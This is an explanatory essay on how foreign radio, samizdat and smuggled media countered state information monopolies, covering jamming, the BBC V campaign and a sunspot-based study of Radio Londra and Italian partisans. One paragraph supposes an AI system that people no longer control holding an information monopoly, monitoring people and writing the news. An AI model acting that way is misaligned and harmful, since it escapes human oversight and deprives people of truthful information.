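# Foreign Broadcasts, Samizdat and Smuggled Media Against State Control of Information

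## What an information monopoly does, and what a rival channel must restore

An information monopoly exists when one authority controls all the legal channels through which people in a country get news and speak to the public. Nazi Germany had one, as did the Soviet Union and the Eastern European states it dominated after the Second World War, and North Korea has one today. In each, some people still learned what their rulers wanted to hide, often through an outside channel, meaning a source produced beyond the authority's reach. During the war the BBC filled that role for much of occupied Europe. Radio Free Europe, an American station, began broadcasting to Eastern Europe in 1950, and Radio Liberty began broadcasting to the Soviet Union in 1953. Both practised surrogate broadcasting, reporting a country's domestic news to its people as a free local station would. East Germans watched West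 German television, and North Koreans have watched smuggled recordings. Soviet readers also had samizdat, uncensored texts that they copied and passed on themselves inside the country, usually using typewriters and carbon paper.

### How the monopoly works

Much of censorship consists of leaving things out. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, Czechoslovakia's state news services waited until 29 April to report the accident. On 5 May they admitted to a "moderate increase of radioactivity", and they never told people how to protect themselves. The historian Oldrich Tuma gave this account at a 2004 conference, which the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact* summarises. States can also use licensing to control the means of copying. Where nobody may own a printing press or a copying machine without a permit, a writer who gets past the censor still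 has no lawful way to make a thousand copies.

Radio is harder to control because signals cross borders without anyone's permission, so governments restricted receivers. The Nazis sold a cheap "People's Receiver" whose limited range made it poor at picking up foreign stations. The Soviet Union built wire-diffusion networks, described in a CIA study of Soviet radio, in which cables carried the state programme to loudspeakers with no tuning dial. North Korean law requires radios to be fixed to state stations. Ordinary Soviet radios had dials, but many lacked the shorter wavelengths on which only foreign stations broadcast, and people paid to have them added. In *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960), officials of the Soviet party's Central Committee complained about this trade. A disabled war veteran who knew radios would add the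 missing band for 250 roubles, and touts approached customers in Moscow department stores as they were buying a set. By 1960, up to 20 million Soviet radios could pick up foreign stations.

Governments used punishment where equipment did not keep people away from foreign radio. On the day Germany invaded Poland, Joseph Goebbels drafted what became the Ministerial Council for the Defense of the Reich's *Decree on Extraordinary Radio Measures* (1939). Anyone who deliberately listened to a foreign station faced penal servitude, or prison in less serious cases, and lost the radio. Anyone who passed on what they had heard, if it could weaken the country's defence, faced penal servitude and in grave cases death. The harsher penalty for repeating a broadcast is revealing because repeating it, unlike listening alone, lets others know that somebody else knows what was said.

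The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, could not hear what was playing in millions of living rooms and relied heavily on informers. It made more than 2,200 arrests in the first ten months, in a country with over 12 million radios, so the decree against foreign listening must have worked mostly through fear, though fear did not stop everyone. Hensle's study of prosecutions in South Baden, *Die Verfolgung des verbotenen Hörens ausländischer Sender*, quotes the confession of a metalworker who listened several more times after his Nazi block warden brought a printed warning to his door, because his curiosity was stronger than his fear. Communist governments also pursued listeners, with varying severity. Polish courts in the early 1950s often sentenced people caught listening to Radio Free Europe to several months of hard labour. In 1980 the Romanian secret police set up a nationwide unit, code-named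 "Ether", to watch the station's listeners, and by the end of the decade it was also watching people who might merely intend to listen, according to research that Germina Nagat presented at the Hoover conference.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Suppose that officials in a small town have been selling the flour meant for its bakery. One night somebody slips a note about it under every door. In the morning every household knows, but each may think it is the only one that does. This is private knowledge, in which many people have the same grievance without knowing that others share it. Philosophers call it mutual knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) notes that it implies nothing about what anyone thinks the others know. Now suppose that each household also watched from a dark window as the messenger went down the whole street. Each then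 knows that the others have the note, which is shared knowledge. But nobody saw anybody else watching, so each household may think its neighbours still believe they are the only ones who know. Finally, suppose that somebody reads the note aloud in the town square at noon, and everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. This creates common knowledge, in which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

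The difference matters because a household that complains to the town hall alone gets a visit from the police, while two hundred households arriving together might get the flour back. Each would go if enough others went. Michael Chwe (2015), in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, gives the example of millions of people who each want to march, but only if a million others do. They may all march or all stay at home, and either way each person's expectation turns out to be right. With only private knowledge, people stay at home, however angry they are. With shared knowledge, each household knows that others might come, but if it believes its neighbours feel alone, it expects them to stay in and so stays in too. Common knowledge removes that doubt, but not the threat from the police.

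Some experimental evidence suggests that the setting in which people hear a message can matter more than its content. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, the political scientist Eric Arias (2018) tested an hour-long audio soap opera against domestic violence in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village in southern Mexico. The slope of the land kept the village loudspeaker from reaching some houses, which created a natural experiment: Arias could compare people within range with similar people outside it. Outside the loudspeaker's range, survey workers gave some households the programme on a CD and described it as a private preview. Within range, the loudspeaker played it to everyone, and some households were also invited to listen together in a cafeteria. In a survey of 340 people over the following days, Arias found no effect from the CD. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage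 points more likely than those with the CD to sign a petition for a support group, even though only about one in four invited households turned up. The study covered only one village, and the two areas may have differed in ways nobody measured. Signing a petition there was also far safer than protesting under a dictatorship. Still, the same recording seems to have had an effect only where people knew that their neighbours could hear it too.

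### Shortwave and jamming

Under an information monopoly, the state controls public communication, but a foreign station could still speak to a whole country at once by shortwave, which uses radio frequencies from about 3 to 30 megahertz. Part of a shortwave signal runs along the ground and soon fades. The rest goes up to the ionosphere, which NASA's *Radio Signal Reflection & Refraction on a Simple Ionosphere Model* describes as a layer of plasma, or electrically charged gas, between 50 and 950 kilometres up, where ultraviolet light from the Sun has ionised the atoms. Waves that meet this layer at a slant bend back down and land far beyond the horizon. A programme sent from the Costa Brava in Spain could reach Moscow by reflecting high above Wrocław in Poland. Ordinary medium-wave (AM) stations reached only a few hundred miles.

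Jamming means transmitting noise on a station's frequency so that listeners cannot hear the station. A radio selects a programme by its frequency, so it plays the noise along with the announcer. According to Pleikys (2006), in *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union*, Soviet technicians used plain electronic noise. From 1964 they also sent out a distorted version of a Moscow station, and from 1976 a tape that mixed a male and a female announcer into a speech-like babble. Operators, mostly women, sat at receivers a few kilometres from the transmitters, searched the dial for forbidden stations and telephoned the transmitter crew when they found one they could hear.

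Jammers were limited by the same physics as the stations they tried to block. In 1951 the Polish government wanted to block Western broadcasts, and a Soviet communications official took a team of specialists to Poland to work out how. Zharov (1951), in *Report to USSR Minister of Communications on Western Broadcasts to Poland*, explained why the Poles could not do it alone. A shortwave transmitter's ground signal reached only about 10 kilometres, and its reflected signal came down at least several hundred kilometres away. Poland was only about 600 kilometres across, so Polish jammers would mostly have been heard in other countries. Covering Poland by ground signal would have taken several hundred stations. Zharov proposed that Soviet transmitters do most of the shortwave jamming for Poland and that Polish transmitters jam broadcasts to parts of the Soviet Union in return. The arrangement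 lasted in some form for decades. The Economist's *Radio jamming eases* (1988) reported that Poland was still paying for jamming from Soviet soil in the 1980s.

The Soviet jamming system had two layers. High-powered transmitters broadcast noise to regions 500 to 3,000 kilometres away, and small ones covered single cities to a distance of about 30 kilometres. The long-range layer was weaker for a while each evening, because the higher shortwave frequencies reflect only where sunlight has charged the ionosphere strongly enough, and dusk comes first to the east. During that time, a jammer far to the east of its target could no longer bounce its noise back to the ground, while a Western station on the same frequency still got through.

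Jamming can cost as much as broadcasting, mainly because one distant transmitter can serve many cities, while each city needs its own equipment to suppress the signal completely (Popular Electronics, *Russian Jamming*, 1959). Broadcasters could also send the same programme on several frequencies at once, forcing the jammers to jam each one. In *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986), Ligachev and Chebrikov listed 13 long-range centres and 81 local ones, with a combined power of about 40,000 kilowatts. Circles with a 30-kilometre radius around 81 cities add up to roughly 1% of Soviet territory. The long-range centres covered about 30%, but less reliably. In *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations* (1982), Sinchenko reported that Soviet Ukraine had 307 transmitters but no jamming equipment in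 16 of its 25 provinces, and thought that proper coverage would take three times as many transmitters.

Nobody outside Moscow knew how much the Soviet Union spent on jamming. In 1980 the BBC estimated the cost at $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year, according to the news agency NZPA's *Russian jamming fails to block radio*. Seven years later the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* cited British experts who put it at $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts. Figures that far apart are guesses, and they came from the broadcasters' side. The number of transmitters is better evidence of the scale of jamming. According to the Hoover conference, the Soviets eventually built some 3,000 jamming transmitters against about 150 Western ones. Pleikys counts at least 1,600 in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria when jamming stopped in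 1988, which is still more than ten to one. Jamming reduced the Soviet audience but did not eliminate it.

### What a rival channel has to do

A channel that gets past the jammers can still fail to change anything. To find where it failed or succeeded, it helps to ask whether it reached people, whether they believed it, whether it showed them that others knew it too, and whether it helped them act.

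Reach is the easiest to measure, though still difficult. Listeners need a radio that receives the right band, a break in the interference and the nerve to tune in. A count should also include people who heard the news from a listener. People who hear a broadcast do not necessarily believe it. The German decree of 1939 opened with the claim that "every word which the opponent broadcasts is of course a lie", and people who had learned to distrust their own government's radio had some reason to question a station that another government paid for.

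On the third question, a radio broadcast falls somewhere between the note and the square. A listener alone in a kitchen knows that the station is addressing the whole country, but cannot tell whether the neighbours are listening, because they keep the volume down too. Semelin (2017), in *Freedom Over the Airwaves*, a history of Western broadcasting and resistance in Eastern Europe, argues that a banned station can for a time stand in for the streets and squares where open dissent is too dangerous. But the historian Istvan Rev argued at the Hoover conference that jamming noise constantly reminded listeners that the authorities were present even behind a closed apartment door. Much probably depended on where people listened. In 1960, Soviet party officials learned that people in Tajikistan were playing foreign stations in teahouses, where everyone could see who else was listening. Some channels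 also left a visible trace, such as the V signs that BBC listeners chalked on walls in occupied Europe.

Helping people act is a separate task, because people who all know about a grievance, and know that they all know, may still have no plan. In the Mexican experiment, villagers invited to hear the soap opera together became more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline. One explanation Arias offers is that the programme taught them how common the violence was without giving them anything to do about it.

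In 1962 the French political thinker Raymond Aron, whom Semelin quotes, valued international broadcasting because it kept totalitarian regimes from "being alone with their peoples". An AI-held monopoly, run by an AI system that people no longer control or by a small group that rules through one, might achieve that isolation. Older monopolies depended on human labour. The Gestapo needed informers, and the jammers needed operators to search the dial. An AI system might do that work itself, as well as write the news and answer people's questions about it. Could a foreign station, a typed copy or a smuggled recording then still reach people, be believed, and let enough of them know about one another to act together?

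## The BBC's V for Victory campaign, 1941–42

The V for Victory campaign was a series of BBC broadcasts that asked people in German-occupied Europe to chalk the letter V on walls, and later to knock, clap and whistle it. It ran from January 1941 to May 1942, when the Allies were still years away from landing an army in France. Listeners could already get the news from London, and the campaign let them see that other people were listening too.

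### An hour indoors

When France surrendered in June 1940, German troops occupied the north and west of the country, and Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy ran the rest. The French had about six and a half million radio sets before the war, according to *Radio France libre*, a teachers' guide from the Musée de l'Ordre de la Libération. Nobody knew how many were now tuned to London. That September, a Parisian wrote to a BBC announcer, "If this reaches you, how will I ever know?" *The War of Words* (Briggs, 1970), a history of the wartime BBC that relies heavily on the corporation's own archives, quotes the letter.

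For a while, some people listened to the BBC openly. In October 1940 the Paris correspondent of a Spanish newspaper described British news pouring out through balconies and windows, and *L'Action Française*, a French paper hostile to the BBC, complained that in certain streets every window was open for the 8.15 broadcast from London. People in those streets knew what their neighbours were hearing, and knew that their neighbours knew the same about them. On 28 October the Vichy government banned listening in public to stations that broadcast "anti-national" propaganda, with a penalty of up to six months in prison.

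At the end of December 1940, General de Gaulle's spokesman Maurice Schumann asked the French over the BBC to stay at home for one hour on the afternoon of New Year's Day. Briggs calls this the first attempt at an organised demonstration of resistance. It was a clever choice, because the police could hardly arrest people for being indoors, and anyone could look out of a window to see whether the street had emptied. But many people stay in on a winter holiday anyway, so a quiet street proved little, and the protest left no visible trace once the hour was over. Briggs gives no count of how many people took part.

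### A letter for two languages

Two weeks later, on 14 January, the BBC's Belgian service introduced a more lasting idea, the letter V as an emblem for a country divided between French and Flemish speakers. Victor de Laveleye, a former Belgian justice minister who ran the service's French-language programme, Radio Belgique, proposed it because V begins both *victoire*, the French for victory, and *vrijheid*, the Flemish for freedom. In a recording described in VRT NWS's *Belgian invented 'V for Victory'*, he explained that the two words went together like the country's two peoples. He also told listeners that if the Germans saw the same sign endlessly repeated, they would understand that they were "surrounded, encircled, by an immense crowd of citizens".

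Belgians had already been chalking "RAF", but a V took only two strokes, as the National WWII Museum's *V for Victory* points out, so whoever chalked it could leave sooner. *Voices in the Darkness* (Lean, 1943), a wartime account by a BBC staff member, names paper clips worn in the buttonhole and "Vive de Gaulle" among scores of other symbols. With so many, a passer-by could easily miss one or fail to see that the people behind them were on the same side. Once most people used the V, passers-by could more easily recognize the marks as support for the same cause.

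The V sign spread faster than de Laveleye had expected. Within days, Belgians were altering posters of the VNV, a pro-German Flemish party, to read VVV. The sign also spread to northern France, because people there listened to Radio Belgique. On 22 January the BBC received a letter from a French Channel port reporting "multitudes of little 'V's". The BBC's French service devoted a programme to the sign on 22 March, and its Dutch service followed on 9 April. A letter from Marseilles in late March claimed that walls, pavements and doors had "not a single space" without a V.

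Using the V also took less trust in the BBC than believing its news bulletins did. In October 1940 a French correspondent had written that people listened to London but "don't know who is telling the truth". The BBC's reputation was recovering, partly because German radio kept predicting a British collapse that never came. But even someone who doubted half the news from London could use the V, because it meant only that they wanted Germany to lose.

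### What a chalk mark could show

A hypothetical clerk in Lille hears the proposal one evening and cannot tell whether anyone else in her street is listening. The next night she chalks a V on a gatepost, which takes a second or two and leaves no handwriting for the police to compare. Elsewhere in the town, people who have never met her do the same. In the morning she walks past eleven Vs that she did not draw, and learns that others heard the call, or heard about it, and were willing to take a small risk. Her neighbours, including those without a radio, see the same marks, and each can guess what the others are thinking when they see a V. If the town fills with Vs, the police have more culprits to look for and each person with chalk is a little safer.

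The authorities in Paris seem to have had trouble catching the people who drew on walls. In April 1941 a newspaper there announced that 6,200 notices had gone out to property owners, concierges and others, holding them responsible for whatever appeared on their walls. This gave the recipients a reason to watch for anyone drawing there.

The number of Vs could mislead, though, because one person could draw hundreds. On Guernsey, one of the German-occupied Channel Islands, a policeman named Kingston Bailey later recalled that he and his colleagues "spent a whole night plastering V signs all over the Island". The historian Gilly Carr recounts in *The Guernsey Police and the V-for-victory campaign* (2021) that at least five policemen took part in the campaign. An islander who saw the signs the next morning might have thought that many people had put them up. This was encouraging for somebody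 who felt alone, but the signs were a poor guide to how many people would join a strike.

### Colonel Britton's army

Douglas Ritchie, an assistant news editor in the BBC's European service, wanted to do much more with the V. In January 1941 he had proposed mobilising listeners as an "underground army" and telling the Germans about it, "in the hope of making their flesh creep". By May he was promising that, when the government gave the word, the BBC would cause "riots and destruction in every city in Europe". The BBC set up a committee and made him chairman. On 6 June Ritchie, who was 36 and had never been a colonel, began to broadcast as "Colonel Britton".

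He spoke in English, which limited his direct audience. BBC colleagues pointed out that about 9% of the Dutch, 8% of Norwegians and only 1.5% of the French knew English. But other services translated his talks, and according to Lean, English was harder to jam because its listeners were scattered across the continent. A local jammer could threaten broadcasts in Danish, which had listeners in one small area.

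At the end of June the campaign began using the Morse code for V, three short signals and a long one, which is also the rhythm that opens Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The European service played it on drums between programmes, and announcers suggested that teachers clap it to call a class to order and that blacksmiths hammer it on their anvils. Unlike a chalked V, the sound left no mark for the police to find, and it let supporters identify themselves to each other, one by knocking on a door in that rhythm and the other by knocking back. On Guernsey, a clerk named Ken Lewis wrote that everybody was "giving the V-knock".

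Ritchie then tried to get everybody to act on the same day. He chose 14 July, the French national holiday, for a demonstration in Paris, and hinted at it on the air. De Gaulle, other exiled governments and Britain's Ministry of Information were unhappy with the plan, and he had to move the date to 20 July and widen the event to all of Europe. A pro-German Dutch newspaper mocked the BBC for announcing a great event and then putting it off for a week.

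At midnight, as Big Ben finished striking, Britton declared that the V army's mobilisation had begun. He read a message from Winston Churchill calling the V "the symbol of the unconquerable will" of the occupied peoples. The Auckland Star's *Silent Warfare* (1941) printed the rest of the broadcast, in which Britton asked little of his army. Its members were to put up Vs, tap out the rhythm for comrades and Germans to hear, and otherwise keep discipline and "wait for word".

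### The Germans take over the V

The Germans first responded with punishment. In March 1941 they punished the French town of Moulins severely for its inscriptions, and by July they had imposed a curfew in Niort, according to the Press Association's *V Campaign*. Their treatment of offenders varied widely. When the head of Guernsey's civilian administration reported some schoolboys for painting Vs, the Germans gave them sweets and a warning. Roy Machon, who made V badges on the island, spent five months in a Munich prison after someone informed on him.

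In the days before the mobilisation, the German propaganda ministry claimed the V for itself. On 17 July the radio commentator Hans Fritzsche said it stood for *Viktoria*, supposedly an old German victory cry, though the ordinary German word for victory is *Sieg*. The Germans hung a huge V on the Eiffel Tower and a thirty-foot banner on the queen's palace in Amsterdam, and renamed a street in Prague Victoria Street. Beethoven was a German composer, and stations under German control began to play his Fifth Symphony.

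Accounts disagree about how well this worked. Defense Media Network's *The 'V for Victory' Campaign*, a popular article, says it "didn't work." Briggs thinks that German skill "neutralized" the sign and that confusion about its meaning lasted for weeks. Lean, who worked alongside the campaigners, also thought the German move intelligent. He argued that propagandists who spend months attaching feelings to a symbol do not want somebody else to attach the opposite ones.

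A chalked V had been evidence of what its author thought mainly because drawing one was forbidden and therefore risky. Once German soldiers were hanging Vs from public buildings, a V on a wall became weaker evidence, because it might be the work of a collaborator or of somebody who knew it was now safe. The German takeover of the symbol also gave people who drew Vs an excuse. In Warsaw, a German court acquitted a man accused of pasting one on a stranger's attaché case.

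People got round the problem by adding marks to the V that the Germans could not easily claim. Norwegians wrote "H 7" beside it for their exiled king, Haakon VII, and elsewhere people added "RAF". In the Netherlands, supporters of Britain wore white Vs and supporters of Germany orange ones. The French writer Jean Guéhenno, whose diary The Cine Tourist quotes, described a "battle of the Vs" in Paris on 25 July. Parisians joked about *Viktoria* and went on cutting Vs, Hs for "honour" and de Gaulle's cross of Lorraine out of métro tickets, which littered the pavements. In unoccupied France, Briggs writes, the V still plainly meant support for Britain. The Germans therefore probably did a good deal of damage to the plain V's value as a symbol, but somewhat less to the campaign as a whole.

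### What the evidence can bear

Defense Media Network calls the V campaign "the most successful propaganda campaign in history", without saying how it measured success. Phillips (2021), in *Eighty years ago, at its darkest hour British propaganda launches its best*, calls it only "arguably" Britain's most successful. The National WWII Museum says the broadcasts of 20 July 1941 went out in 60 languages, which is implausible because the BBC had only 45 foreign-language services even at the end of 1943.

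Much of the BBC's own evidence came from letters. According to Mediapart, just over 1,000 from France got past the censors between July 1940 and August 1944, fewer than one a day from a country of some 40 million people. Those who took the trouble and risk of writing were surely keener than most listeners. Their letters are reliable evidence that there were Vs in their streets, but not of what most people thought.

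German and Vichy reactions are also weak evidence of the campaign's effect, though Allied newspapers made full use of them. When Vichy tightened its listening rules in October 1941, the Gisborne Herald's *Ban on British Radio* (1941) called the measures "a tribute to the effectiveness" of the BBC. A ban suggests that officials thought people were listening, but it is much weaker evidence that listeners did as London asked. Officials facing unrest also had their own reasons to blame foreigners for it. The BBC's analysts took Axis complaints about British intrigue in Yugoslavia as a sign that the campaign mattered. Briggs calls their assessment naive, since Yugoslav fighters were already doing far more than Colonel Britton had suggested.

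The best evidence comes from Guernsey, because the islanders wrote it down for themselves. Most of the island's occupation diaries mention the broadcasts. The policeman Jack Harper later wrote that he and his colleagues felt Britton "was talking to us and inciting us to action", and Bailey wrote that they felt part of Britton's army. London had apparently never counted the islanders among its recruits. This strongly suggests that a broadcast could lead people to act and to feel part of something larger. But the policemen wrote after the war, and Guernsey is a small island where almost everyone understood English.

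Ritchie also asked listeners to hoard nickel and copper coins, which Germany could use as metal. Lean reports that within a month a Norwegian newspaper found two kinds of coin had disappeared from circulation. This is at least something people did, though they often hoard metal money in wartime without encouragement from the radio.

Sabotage increased across Europe in the summer and autumn of 1941. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, which brought Europe's Communist parties fully into the resistance just as the campaign reached its height. Briggs thinks the invasion mattered far more than any broadcast from London. When the BBC reviewed the campaign that October, it could not tell whether outbreaks in Czechoslovakia were spontaneous, organised by local leaders, or prompted by broadcasts from Moscow or London.

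### Calling people out too soon

The argument that ended the campaign began before anyone had chalked a V. In June 1940 the BBC's director-general, Frederick Ogilvie, wanted the corporation to adopt the motto "Every patriot a saboteur". The idea was rejected at a meeting with government officials, on the grounds that premature efforts led the Germans to execute "the best people before the time was ripe". A listener in unoccupied France described the same difficulty in a letter in May 1941, writing that many people were speaking of revolt, but "what can we do? We have no weapons".

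In February 1941 large numbers of people in Amsterdam went on strike, and the Germans crushed it. Historians cited by Briggs found fewer expressions of anti-German feeling in the Netherlands afterwards than in the ten months before. The BBC had not called the strike, but the case gives some support to those who feared that a failed rising would weaken a resistance movement.

Ritchie knew the danger, and used to say that his job was to apply "the brake and the accelerator at the same time". He asked for acts too small to punish easily. Workers could lose their tools or send letters to the wrong address, and people could clog the railways by travelling more than they needed to. In August 1941 he launched a "go slow" campaign, with 15 September as "Tortoise Day", and described it as a drill for bolder collective action when the time came. His defenders argued, reasonably, that people who have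 spent years alone with their anger are unlikely to rise together on the day an army lands. Lean thought the V had broken the isolation that countless letters described.

Nobody in London could control how far listeners went, and the broadcasts did not always keep to small acts. Britton also encouraged listeners to take food from German stores. In 1942 the Germans caught Guernsey policemen doing this to feed hungry islanders. Five of the men who had painted Vs later passed through a total of 38 Nazi prisons and camps. Early in 1942 the British politician Stafford Cripps told listeners on Britton's programme to "strike now", although six months earlier they had been told to wait for word.

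By then Ritchie had lost control of the campaign. The Special Operations Executive, which ran British sabotage in Europe, had its own plans and did not share them with him. BBC language services doubted that one speaker could suit every country. His colleague Elizabeth Barker suggested starting with separate "exercises" that people in each country were perhaps already practising, and then telling each country about the others. In the autumn of 1941 a new government body, the Political Warfare Executive, took charge of propaganda to occupied Europe and replaced Ritchie's committee with its own. He complained in December that its regional directors had "done their best to kill" the campaign. Briggs thinks he was largely right, though people above the directors made the decision.

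In May 1942 the Executive ordered an end to the broadcasts because of the course of the war. Britain had suffered its worst defeats since 1940 in the first months of the year, an early landing in France was out of the question, and German firing squads were executing many people. Even Lean, who thought the campaign had succeeded in petty sabotage and in wearing down German morale, judged it premature as political warfare because it had no support "from the air, sea or land". Britton told his listeners that he would not speak again until he had a particular line of action to recommend. Apart from a talk that Christmas, Ritchie stayed off the air until 1944, when he returned as a member of the Allied supreme command's staff.

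## BBC radio and the Italian resistance, 1943–45

During the Second World War, the BBC's Italian service, which Italians called Radio Londra, broadcast news, commentary and coded instructions to Italy. It mattered most from September 1943. By the end of that month Allied troops held the south of the country, Germany held the rest with the help of Italian forces loyal to Mussolini, and bands of partisans were beginning to fight the occupiers. Some Italian listeners were armed and Allied troops were already on the mainland, whereas the BBC's V campaign had asked mostly unarmed people to draw a V and wait for an army that was years away.

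About 200,000 partisans took part over the whole war, many of them former soldiers who had kept their weapons, according to the American Economic Association's *Radio war* (2020). Only a few thousand were active in the autumn of 1943. The partisans fought in small brigades that got few directions from their national leaders and had no representatives in the Allied command. They needed supplies and advance notice of what the Allies would do.

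### What Radio Londra broadcast

The BBC's Italian service grew from 15 minutes a day in 1939 to four and a quarter hours after September 1943, according to *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020), an economic study of the broadcasts' effects. News bulletins went out at half past every hour from the afternoon until 11.30 pm. *La voce di Londra*, at 4.30 and 10.30 pm, offered half an hour of news, commentary, interviews and radio plays about episodes of the war. A shorter programme for "fighters and workers", at 6.30 am and 5.30 pm, covered the fighting in Italy. It also carried messages to the families of captured soldiers (l'Unità, 2001), which gave relatives of missing men a reason to listen, whatever they thought of the British.

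The BBC's policy was to report facts first. A British directive of September 1940 said that Italians had been starved of the truth for seventeen years, and told propagandists to "first and foremost give them facts" and only then background. Historians largely credit this policy for the trust Italians came to place in the BBC.

After the bulletins, an announcer often read out "special messages" such as "My beard is blond" or "The hen laid an egg". Britain's Special Operations Executive had agreed the meaning of each phrase beforehand with a particular group. A brigade expecting a parachute drop of weapons, for example, went to the field if it heard its phrase after the news that evening and stayed hidden if it did not. Other phrases cancelled an operation or confirmed that a courier had arrived. Because the words meant nothing beyond what the two sides had agreed, a German officer listening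 in had little to decipher, and Gagliarducci and colleagues know of no evidence that the Germans ever worked the messages out. Ordinary listeners could not understand them either, but they could gather that somebody was waiting for orders.

The BBC also gave the partisans some information openly, including targets to sabotage and warnings of areas the Allies were about to attack. All of this depended on reception, and a brigade that heard only static at half past ten could miss a delivery of weapons.

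### Who was listening

Few Italians owned a radio. Italy had about a million sets in 1944, while Germany had more than 16 million in 1943, according to *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020), a study of the BBC's effect on Germans. But anti-fascists built receivers at home, and Italians often listened in groups, some of them in clandestine centres. Listening together also gave them shared knowledge of the news.

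In 1940 the fascist government set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations in the main towns. In 1941 the penalty for listening to the BBC was two months in prison, a fine of 1,000 lire and confiscation of the radio. During the occupation, Mussolini's military police still reported that Radio Londra's propaganda was widespread, and wanted either to confiscate people's radios or to restrict the sets to a single Italian station.

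The only survey of the audience comes from Sicily in autumn 1943, a few months after the Allies landed. Social scientists working for the Allied armies' Psychological Warfare Branch found that 61% of respondents had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. Asked which station was the most credible, 22% named the BBC and 47% named Radio Palermo, which the Allies ran from a captured transmitter. Asked which was the least credible, 42% named fascist and German radio. Among people who listened to those stations, 66% were interested in the music and only 7% in the news.

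These answers are probably biased in the Allies' favour, because the researchers worked for the army that had just taken the island and the top-ranked station belonged to that army. Sicilians had also escaped the long German occupation that followed further north, so people in Milan or Bologna may not have listened as often. Still, it is unlikely that most of the 61% falsely claimed to listen, and historians of the period agree that the BBC had a large and trusting audience.

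### Using the Sun as an experiment

The broadcasts' effect is harder to measure than the size of their audience. Simply comparing towns with good and bad reception is misleading because northern towns were closer to the BBC's transmitters and heard it better, while most of the fighting took place further south, near the front. This makes it look as though the BBC reduced resistance.

Gagliarducci and colleagues avoided this problem by using sunspots, the dark patches that multiply on the Sun's surface when it is active. Popular Italian radios could receive only medium wave, so the BBC broadcast to them on that band at night, when medium waves bounce off the ionosphere and can travel the 800 miles or so to Italy. The signal reaching Italy was weaker in months with many sunspots, because an active Sun disturbs the ionosphere, and it was also weaker in months with long days. These changes affected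 towns differently, because the strength of a reflected signal depends partly on the receiver's distance from the transmitter.

The researchers used software developed for the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, to estimate the signal between 9.30 and 11.30 pm in each of 5,873 municipalities, month by month. They then estimated this equation:

*episodes*ᵢₜ = α + β × *signal*ᵢₜ + γ × *weather*ᵢₜ + ρᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

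Here *i* is a municipality, *t* is a month, and *episodes* is the measure of resistance. The term ρᵢ accounts for whatever stayed the same about a municipality, such as its mountains or its distance from London, and δₜ accounts for whatever affected the whole country in a given month, such as an Allied offensive. The weather term covers rain, cloud and temperature, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is β, the change in episodes that goes with one more decibel of signal.

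If the signal improves from one month to the next by three decibels in a town near Turin and by one in a town near Florence, the equation removes the one-decibel gain they share. β then depends on whether resistance rose more in the town that gained the extra two decibels. This is close to an experiment because nobody chose which town would gain more. The BBC's medium-wave transmitters kept the same sites, frequencies and power throughout, and even its engineers could not reliably predict reception in a particular place. Another economist used the ionosphere similarly to study Radio Liberty.

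The changes in signal were not quite an experiment, though, because they followed a geographical pattern, and so did the war as the front moved north. If the two patterns coincided, the researchers would mistake the front's effects for the BBC's. When they allowed each province its own steady trend over time, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter. They also replaced the real signal 1,000 times with one simulated from sunspots between 1947 and 2017. Almost none of these false signals produced an effect as large as the real one, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

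### Counting reprisals

Nobody recorded partisan activity by town and month, so Gagliarducci and colleagues counted German and fascist violence against it instead. They used an atlas, compiled by Italian and German historians, of more than 5,500 episodes of violence, with 23,000 victims, between July 1943 and May 1945. They included only episodes that were a response to partisan or civilian resistance, such as reprisals, round-ups and punitive expeditions, from ten months before the liberation of each provincial capital to about a month after it. Municipalities averaged about one such episode every twenty months, and 64% had none.

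When the BBC's signal was one standard deviation (about 5.4 decibels) stronger, there were 0.16 more episodes per municipality per month, an increase of about three times the monthly average of 0.05. The rise was steeper for episodes with civilian victims than for those with partisan victims. Partisans attacked and then hid, and the troops searching for them often killed villagers instead. If the broadcasts did help the partisans, civilians suffered much of the resulting violence.

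The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A statistical model better suited to rare events gave a rise of almost two times the average instead of three. The standard deviation includes differences between near and distant towns, and between summer and winter, that the equation is designed to remove. The changes in signal that the researchers could compare were therefore smaller than 5.4 decibels, so the headline figure is partly an extrapolation.

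Reprisals are also an imperfect measure of resistance. A brigade that collected its weapons and got away unseen does not appear in the data, while a nervous garrison could respond to a minor incident with a massacre. German troops were also more aggressive near the front, whatever the partisans did. To check that they were measuring resistance and not general brutality, the researchers looked separately at killings unconnected with resistance, such as racist murders and killings by retreating troops, and found no statistically significant effect. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the estimate was less precise than the one for retaliation against partisan attacks, but not much smaller. The published figures imply that the unconnected killings rose by about two times their average, compared with the reported 2.3 times for retaliation.

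In another check, the effect was larger where partisan brigades operated, as expected, but the difference was again small, at about 7%. This may be because the maps show where brigades were active at some point in the war, but not when.

### Coordinating and persuading

Radio Londra tried both to persuade people, by changing what they believed or wanted, and to coordinate those who already wanted the same thing, by helping them act at the right place and time. Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that it did a good deal of coordinating but played only a minor role in mobilising civilians against the regime.

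The researchers' best argument that the BBC helped the resistance by passing on instructions, rather than by changing minds, is that its effect didn't seem to last. Someone the BBC had turned against the fascists in March should still have opposed them in June, whereas a message about tonight's parachute drop is useless tomorrow. Once the researchers accounted for current reception, good reception over the previous two or four months made no detectable difference. Their estimates are precise enough that a lasting effect even half as large as the immediate one is unlikely. However, good news can also make people bolder for a week or two, and in monthly data that would look much the same as the effect of a well-timed instruction.

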